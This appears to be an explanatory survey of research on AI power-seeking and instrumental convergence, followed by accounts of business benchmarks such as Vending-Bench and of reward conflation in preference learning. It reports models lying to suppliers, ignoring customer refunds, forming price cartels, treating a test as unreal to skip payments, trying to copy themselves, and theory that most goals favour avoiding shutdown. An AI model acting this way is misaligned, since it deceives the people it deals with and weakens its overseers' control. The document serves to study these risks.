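| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases, although nobody assumed that the player likes being alive.

The general argument works by swapping rewards. Suppose the region to the right contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, and perhaps more. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies produces a function that makes going right better. Different functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements of rewards favour right as favour left.

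Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, that average depends only on where it ends up. When the agent could settle in at least two other states, most arrangements of the rewards make one of them better than being shut down. In the real Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghost can reach thousands of final states.

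"Most" here means most arrangements when each is weighted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions.

### Agents that are not optimal

The counting argument does not require agents to find the best policy, which few trained agents do. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. They call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged to make it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

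In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because we can swap the utility of death with that of either fruit. A program that goes left regardless of its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

In machine learning, the relevant procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces an agent. Developers want training methods they can apply to many different tasks. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as these methods improve, they will become more retargetable and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

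The theorem is general enough to cover a procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This procedure keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three, although it has no goal that being alive could help it achieve. So an agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without being willing to give up anything for power.

### How strong is the convergence?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an agent would choose if it maximised expected utility and we knew almost nothing about its utility function. He assumes only that we treat all outcomes alike when assigning probabilities to utility functions, rule out no function that distinguishes between outcomes, and give zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all of them.

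Power is a convergent goal in his weak sense if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what makes one position more powerful.

Convergence is strict if the stronger position offers every lottery over outcomes that the weaker one does, and at least one more. The agent can't do worse in the stronger position, but it may have no use for what was added. Convergence is absolute if the stronger position extends the agent's options in every direction, so that the agent can improve its odds of getting whatever it likes best. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come closest to this, though Tarsney says that supposing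 they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

The guarantee is weaker if the stronger position offers more options, but different ones. If its options include the weaker position's only after we relabel the outcomes, convergence may be only weak. Convergence is strict if, after the relabelling, the stronger position also extends those options in every direction.

Many pairs of positions are not related in any of these ways. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions could settle how these pairs compare, and we can follow his proof with four outcomes. One position gives the agent a veto, which removes one outcome and leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Another gives it a boost, which raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each.

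| Agent | Expected utility of veto | Expected utility of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, three worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nearly all agents will choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. So any ranking that puts one position above the other gives the wrong prediction for some population of agents.

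An observer who knows a little about the population can do better. In this example, an agent prefers the veto exactly when its two middle outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst outcomes together. If the utilities are independent and uniform, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either position.

The gap also matters less when we compare different amounts of the same resource, because an agent with more money can usually do whatever it could have done with less. The gap causes problems when an agent has to choose between different kinds of power, which is common because gaining one kind often means giving up another.

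### When near-absolute power is available

Near-absolute power is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any position could be better for an agent, whatever its goal, so Tarsney expects the prediction that agents will seek power to be much more precise when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

On a scale where an agent's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, an agent with an expected utility of 0.5 will accept almost a 50% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at the best. If its expected utility is already 0.95, it will accept a risk of just under 5%. An agent that is already doing well therefore has much less reason to gamble. Tarsney adds that the thesis may predict little in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can come close to absolute power and an agent that tries to get it must give up other things it wants, such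 as a quiet life.

An agent can have power over an outcome without taking that power from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares studied an earlier model of agents that acquire resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* explains that their model predicts rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this benefits them more than taking the resources by force or other means. The model also predicts that such agents will not leave humans alone unless they value the state of the regions where humans live.

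### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his ends, but he does not try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. If an agent only wants to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

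The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the whole planet into computers. Mathematicians and AI systems proved it in November 2026 without doing so. If an agent can reach its goal with the resources it has, gathering more may not be worth the effort.

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we treat as a random sample of all possible desires. She can care about how a result came about as well as the result itself, so no two actions have the same consequences for her. If she has only one choice to make, between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one action would make her rich, because she will have no later decisions in which to spend the money.

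He does find three biases. When Sia has at least three options, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose our uncertainty about how much she wants any given result has a standard deviation of σ. An even gamble between two results averages out some of the variation, so its standard deviation is σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. A sure result is therefore more likely than the gamble to be very good or very bad by her standards, and so more likely to be the best of several options.

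Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires, at least in many simple cases, because a future self with different desires might choose things she does not want now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes this part of the thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she will take today's only one time in ten. This bias is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival.

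In Gallow's example, Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so random desires tend to favour it, although it may kill her. Plans that involve seeking power may also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that this counts against such plans while their greater number counts in their favour, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

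Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. He proves that, under his assumptions, each of n available actions has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so if Sia has three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

The roulette example depends on counting each further round as a new result that Sia may want for its own sake. If she wants something outside the game, such as a cure for a disease, more rounds give her no new options. Tarsney's results also go some way towards showing that agents will pursue useful positions. If a position extends an agent's options in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept some risk, though perhaps only a tiny one, to reach it. Tarsney remarks that an even chance of the first superintelligent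 AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin holds that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts he considers do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

### From options to catastrophe

Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need a stronger premise than Bostrom's thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) states this premise as the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Supporting the premise would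 require showing that AI agents lack such scruples or that their desire for power outweighs them.

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show this, since an agent might want to keep its options open in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

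He also doubts that the results would hold after a simple change to the environment. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this prediction is good, and we have an easy way to make agents safe, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and would not be drawn to them. In the second case, the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to its behaviour.

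The best answer to this is probably to consider only agents with goals in the outside world. Such an agent has little use for sheep, but it can use energy and money. Predicting behaviour then requires an assumption about goals, but a fairly modest one for an AI system that people build to do work.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would describe a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Similarly, an AI system's training may make some goals far more likely than others, however many rearrangements are possible.

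This is right, so the theorems can't replace evidence about training, but they help show what that evidence has to establish. If most goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, developers need grounds for thinking that training has produced one of the exceptions, or has given the agent other values that outweigh this reason. Turner and colleagues suspect that such exceptions may be hard to specify, but they stress that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

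Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models understand unstated limits on a goal, but watching AI agents act when money or power is at stake could give us stronger evidence.

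### An agent that only gathers resources

In *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent to which almost nothing matters except resources. A future observation that the agent cannot influence, such as a signal from a distant galaxy, will determine whether it wants as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible. The two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose there are k paperclips, and the agent has the resources to make or destroy r of them once it learns its goal, where r is no larger than k. If it wants more paperclips, it ends up with k + r and a utility of k + r. If it wants fewer, it ends up with k − r and a utility of −(k − r). Its expected utility beforehand is

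½(k + r) − ½(k − r) = r.

The existing paperclips cancel out, so the agent has no reason to make or destroy any yet. Its expected utility equals the amount of resources it holds.

Armstrong proposes this agent as a measure of how strongly other agents accumulate resources, and as a model of behaviour to avoid. One might also try to build a system that pursues its own goal while limiting what a pure resource gatherer could achieve in its place. Nobody has worked out whether this is feasible.

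r measures only the power to make and destroy paperclips. An agent waiting to learn whether it wants more trees or fewer would gather seedlings and saws instead. The paperclip agent might most want to chair a committee that decides how many paperclips there will be. That position would not interest the tree agent.

We could make the agent more general by supposing it has yet to learn which of many goals it has. It would then value each state by how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over those goals, which is essentially what POWER measures. This average depends on how probable each goal is. If we give all the probability to a goal that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

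No choice of probabilities is neutral. We cannot spread probability evenly over every possible utility value, and spreading it evenly over outcomes gives different results depending on how finely we divide them, as Dreamland shows. Money works well as a general measure among people because much of what they want is for sale. It would be far less useful for judging the prospects of an agent that wanted something nobody could sell it.

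## What happens when AI agents are scored by money or power?

An AI agent that gathers money or power in a test may do so for several reasons. Suppose an agent runs a shop for a year and finishes with $5,000. Its owner may have told it to make as much money as possible. The owner may instead have told it to buy a delivery van, and it saved up for one. Or it may have accumulated money that its instructions didn't call for. We can call these instructed, instrumental and unprompted resource-seeking. The theory of convergent resources is about the instrumental kind, but many of the tests measure the instructed kind, because they tell the agent to raise its balance.

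### Points, power and harm in text games

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early large test that tracked AI agents' power as well as their score. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with over half a million scenes. In each scene, the player picks one of several actions, and the game awards points for certain achievements. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for how much power the player gained, how much harm other characters suffered, and whether the player did things like lying or stealing.

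The researchers compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning to score points with one that picked its actions at random. The trained agent sought more power, showed less concern for other characters' wellbeing and behaved less ethically. The researchers also found that prompting language models to behave ethically made them less harmful, though they usually scored fewer points. They concluded that scoring well conflicts somewhat with behaving well, but that an agent can improve at both.

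Nobody told the trained agent to gain power. It may have done so instrumentally, if money and influence early in a story led to points later. But a single action can also bring points and power at once. A character who wins an election gets points for the achievement along with the office, and the labels record a gain in power even if the agent was pursuing only points. To separate these cases, one could look for scenes where taking the powerful position leads to fewer points, since an agent pursuing only points would turn it down.

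### A year with a vending machine

Newer tests use the resource itself as the score. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders goods by email, and instructs a second program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies.

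The simulation calculates sales from each product's reference price, the number of units sold at that price, and its price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts sales by 15%, to an average of 8.5 cans. If the agent pays $1.00 a can, its daily profit rises from $10.00 to $10.20. If it finds a supplier who charges $0.50, the same price rise lowers its daily profit from $15.00 to $14.45. The simulation also adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of goods in the machine.

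Each of these jobs is easy, but the models of early 2025 could not keep doing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its shortest run, however, Claude acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when a model's working memory filled up.

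Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes running the business harder. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, send different goods than promised or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. A run lasts one simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than 10 days in a row. An agent that bought and sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The instructions tell the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and add that it will be "judged solely on" its balance at the end of the year.

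In early 2026 Futurism reported average balances of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By November the best average was twice that of Opus 4.6. Most of the figures below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a report on the November standings, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

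| Model | Developer | Average closing balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Small gaps in this table mean little because each average comes from only a few runs. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's balance a margin of plus or minus $1,074, which is more than the gap between its balance and Gemini 4 Carbon's.

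### What the balance measures

The closing balance is a good measure of sustained competence because an agent has to keep ordering, stocking and pricing for a year to turn $500 into $15,000. If it loses track of a delivery, the vending machine stands empty. Andon Labs found that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get low prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The balance also doesn't need a judge, unlike the harm labels in MACHIAVELLI.

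The score leaves out the cost of running the agent. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. A business owner would care about the second figure, but the agents never see the fees.

The balance alone also reveals little about why an agent succeeds or fails. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending benchmark, makes this point about final outcomes. Researchers have built similar simulations of online shops and a supermarket, some of which trace gains and losses to particular actions.

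Claude Fable 5.2's score of $9,628 reflects what the model believed about the test as well as its business skill. According to 新智元, it recognised that it was in a test and recalled from the published paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of its low score.

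A score in dollars can even favour doing very little if the test is short. In *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. It came close to success but failed in some curious ways. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* went further by letting models think up their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help.

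All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all of them. Three days is too short for most businesses to earn back what they spend on advertising, so the ranking mainly reflects which agents spent least. The simulated year avoids this problem because an agent that does nothing there goes bankrupt.

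### Suppliers, customers and rivals

A dollar gained by cheating a supplier raises the balance as much as a dollar gained by honest bargaining. Andon Labs reads the models' emails, notes and reasoning to find out how they earn their money. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

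By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

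TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty.

These games take place in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Each agent is still scored on its own balance, so rivals can gain by agreeing to keep prices high. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, and TechRepublic reports that it also broke 11 truces. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time.

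An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, went beyond fixing prices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In five arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a cartel. In another set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Part of the difference may be because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but even allowing for that, it tried to coordinate more than twice as often.

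Fable 5 pursued money because its instructions told it to, and it sought control over its rival's supplies as a means of influencing the rival's prices. Neither behaviour is evidence that the model values money or control when no task calls for them. Fable 5 also appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, and at one point it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. This makes it harder to predict how it would treat real customers.

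However, the instructions do not fully explain the misconduct. Only Opus 5 colluded, although Opus 5.5 had the same goal and opportunities. The instruction to maximise the balance explains why both models pursued money, but the difference in what they did to get it must come mostly from the models themselves.

### Does cheating pay?

If models had to cheat to earn well, the closing balance would partly measure willingness to cheat. The evidence on whether they have to is mixed. Opus 5.5 clearly got a better price by using the $1.00 quote it invented. But according to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any model in that comparison that did lie. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 and still beat Opus 5. That sum is about 7% of what GPT-5.6 Sol makes in a year on its own. Fable 5 formed cartels but finished behind both of its rivals.

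Claude Opus 4.8 seems to be an example of the opposite. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but a change in its training may also explain the lower score. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk by Petersson, reports that Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills, and that Petersson connected this with the lower score.

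Comparisons between models can't settle the question, because models differ in skill as well as scruples. It would be more informative to run the same model with and without a rule against lying and compare the balances. TechRepublic reports a similar comparison of conduct in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which concerns AI systems that manage other AI systems. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Like the results of the ethical prompts in MACHIAVELLI, this suggests that developers can change how an agent pursues a score without changing the score, though how much money the agent would give up is a separate question.

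### Gathering more than the task needs

Vending-Bench cannot reveal unprompted resource-seeking, because its task calls for as much money as possible. Researchers need tasks in which the agent can have enough of a resource, like those in *BioBlue* (2025), a set of simple text-based experiments on language models. In some of these tasks, the model has to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. If the target is 10 units, having 15 is as bad as having 5. In another, the model has to avoid exhausting a renewable resource, and in others it has to balance several goals.

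The models usually began well, which suggests that they understood the instructions, and in some trials they succeeded to the end. In others, they later began to push a quantity ever higher even though the task set a target for it, or to pursue one goal and neglect the rest. The researchers compare this to a runaway optimiser. They stress that the models did not simply become confused, since their errors tended to go in the same direction.

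The model was not instructed to behave this way, since the instructions penalised having too much. The behaviour does not look instrumental either, because the surplus had no other use in the task. That leaves unprompted seeking, but only in a weak sense. A language model tends to continue patterns in the text before it, so a model that has increased a number several times may keep increasing it for that reason alone. Showing that it seeks the surplus in a stronger sense would require evidence that it gives up something else to get it, or that it looks for new ways to get it when the usual one stops working.

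*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), named after a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, tests models for instrumental behaviour. It compares models trained mainly by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers expected the first group to pursue more goals that nobody had given them. In early experiments, a model told to make money tried to copy itself, presumably as a means to that goal, since a second copy could earn more. The result would be more worrying if the model had also tried to copy itself during a task where copies were of no use.

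An agent can also gather too much by mistake. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most successful run on the original Vending-Bench, its storeroom filled up because it ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using those it already had. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to mismanagement. The mistake did not lower the agent's score, because net worth included unsold stock at the price the agent had paid. Spending $300 on drinks it would never sell would leave its score unchanged, whereas in Vending-Bench 2 the same purchase would lower the score by $300 because only money in the bank counts.

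Caution can also look like greed. Suppose an owner tells an agent to have $5,000 for a van by December and says that any more would be useless. If the agent has $5,600 in November, it may be keeping a reserve in case customers demand refunds. A fairer test would let the agent buy the van as soon as it had the money, then offer it more sales that would take time away from another assigned job. If it neglected the job to make those sales, its instructions could not explain the choice. The researchers would still have to check that it had understood the instructions and was not saving for some other purpose. Asking models how much they would like money or power is easier, but it does not show what they would neglect to get it.

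## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as if it were an end?

An agent that gathers more of something than it can use may be following its reward. Suppose a developer wants an AI assistant to take a music fan to concerts. The fan has to queue for tickets, so the developer also gives the assistant a small reward for each day the fan queues. Marklund and colleagues show that such a reward can make an agent give up on concerts and choose the queue every day. They call this mistake conflation, because the reward mixes things that are good in themselves with things that are good because of what they lead to.

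### Mixing reward with value

A proxy conflates reward and value if it mixes a state's own reward with the total reward an agent can expect from there onward:

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s).

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy, and V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. The degree of conflation is β, where 0 < β ≤ 1. When β is 1, the proxy is just the value. The constants c > 0 and k change only the proxy's unit and zero, so they don't affect which policy is best.

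Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited future. A simple total would grow forever, so they subtract the best policy's average from each reward before adding them up. The value of a state is then how far ahead of that average an agent can expect to get by starting there.

### A fan who never hears the music

Their example has three states, which we can picture as kinds of day. An ordinary day has a reward of 0, a day in the queue −1, and a day with a concert M, which we will set at 20. Each day the assistant chooses to "move" or "stay".

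- After an ordinary day, moving leads to the queue with probability ε, which we will set at 1/100 because tickets rarely go on sale. Otherwise the next day is ordinary too. Staying always leads to another ordinary day.
- After a day in the queue, moving leads to a concert, and staying leads to another day in the queue.
- After a concert, the next day is ordinary whatever the assistant does.

The best policy is always to move. On average, the fan then has 100 ordinary days, one day in the queue and one concert before the cycle starts again. She collects 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. The general formula is

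average reward = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

If the assistant never tried to get tickets, the average would be 0. If it kept her in the queue forever, the average would be −1, the worst possible result.

Suppose the proxy gives 1 for a day in the queue and otherwise matches the true reward. Going to concerts then earns 21 per 102-day cycle, or about 0.21 a day, while staying in the queue earns 1 a day. An assistant that maximises the proxy will therefore keep the fan in the queue forever. Her true reward will be −1 a day, which is worse than if the assistant had done nothing.

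The proxy still gives 20 times as much for a concert as for a day in the queue, but the assistant can collect the concert reward only about one day in 102 and the queueing reward every day. Even a queueing reward of 0.2 would keep the fan in the queue.

### How much conflation does it take?

To find the degree of conflation in this proxy, we need the values of the three states. If we set the value of an ordinary day at 0, a day in the queue has a value of 18.63 and a concert day has a value of 19.81. The last two values are close because someone in the queue today can be at the concert tomorrow. The next table mixes these values with the true rewards.

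| Degree of conflation β | Proxy for a day in the queue | Proxy for a concert day | Average proxy from going to concerts | True reward per day if the assistant maximises the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | −1 |

The change comes at a β of about 0.06, when a day in the queue starts to earn more reward than the average day of an assistant that goes to concerts. Conflation does the fan no harm below this point, but gives her the worst possible result above it. The proxy that gives a reward of 1 for queueing has a β of about 0.1.

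Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of conflation leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. If a concert were worth 1,000 and tickets went on sale one day in 1,000, a β of about 0.002 would be enough to produce that result. But for any given M and ε, some degree of conflation does no harm, so we can't tell whether a proxy is good enough without knowing the environment where the agent will use it.

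They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states have high rewards but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true rewards are well below average. The concert example depends on both properties. If the fan could go to a concert every day, 20 a day would far exceed 1. If she could queue only once per concert, the assistant could collect the extra reward only by taking her to concerts. And if queueing were about as pleasant as her average day, keeping her in the queue would do her little harm.

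### Rewarding progress safely

Developers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent that gets a reward only at the end may take a long time to learn anything. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, in which an agent steering a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles around the destination, collecting reward without arriving.

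In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. In the simplest version, the agent gives back the reward for progress when it loses that progress, so riding in circles earns nothing overall. The assistant would get 1 when the fan joined the queue and lose 1 when she left it. Every further day in the queue would still have a reward of −1, so the assistant would get nothing extra for keeping her there.

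### Why people's choices produce conflation

Nobody has to reward the queue deliberately. When developers learn a reward function from people's choices, they typically show someone two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. The usual method of inferring a reward function from the answers assumes that people choose by adding up the rewards within each clip:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

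R_A and R_B are the total rewards in the two clips. If they are equal, people choose each clip half the time. If R_A is greater than R_B by 1, people choose clip A about 73% of the time.

But people also think about what will happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a small penalty for each step. In one clip the robot takes a single step to the left, and in the other it takes two steps in another direction. People may well prefer the longer clip if they think it brings the robot closer to the treasure, but the usual method predicts that they will prefer the single step because its penalty is smaller. Similarly, someone who cares only about winning at chess may still prefer clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen.

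Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest that people judge a clip by its total reward plus the value they expect from its final state. Suppose the fan compares two clips that start in the queue, one ending at a concert and the other with her still in the queue. The starting day is the same, so only the values of the final days matter, and these differ by about 1.2. She chooses the concert clip only about 77% of the time, because in the other clip she can still go to the concert tomorrow. A program that assumes she was only adding up rewards will conclude that a concert is about 1.2 better than a day in the queue, when the true difference is 21.

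Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If people choose in this way, the clips are one step long, each pair starts from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the usual method learns a reward equal to the value plus a constant. In other words, β is 1. They also prove that an agent trained on this reward in the three-state example will stay in the queue forever for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as

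M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

When ε is 1/100, M only needs to be slightly above 1.01, so the failure no longer requires a large prize. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value, and the expected result is still severe misalignment.

### What are people judging?

These results depend on people judging clips by how promising the final state is. People might instead judge by regret, which is how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The usual method then learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others.

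In the concert example, moving has an advantage of 0 on every day. Staying in the queue has an advantage of about −1.19, and staying at home on an ordinary day about −0.19. An agent trained on these numbers would go to concerts. This may help explain why the usual method often works well in practice even though it describes people's choices poorly. But Marklund and colleagues note that agents did badly in some environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

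People probably do some of both. Marklund and Van Roy cite an earlier experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which the learned reward functions reflected future rewards. This suggests that at least some choices depend on what people anticipate.

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy also propose learning two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for the value people expect. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward function will represent what people want even if their beliefs about the environment are false. If someone wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, the error ends up in the value function.

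The choice of clips still matters. One-step clips that start from the same state reveal only the values of the final states, because the starting state's reward cancels out. Marklund and colleagues also warn that perfectly separating reward from value may be too difficult, and that even slight conflation could cause severe misalignment.

### Stuck on the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. A program made the comparisons in most runs, using the game's true score, and human contractors made them in the rest.

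The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

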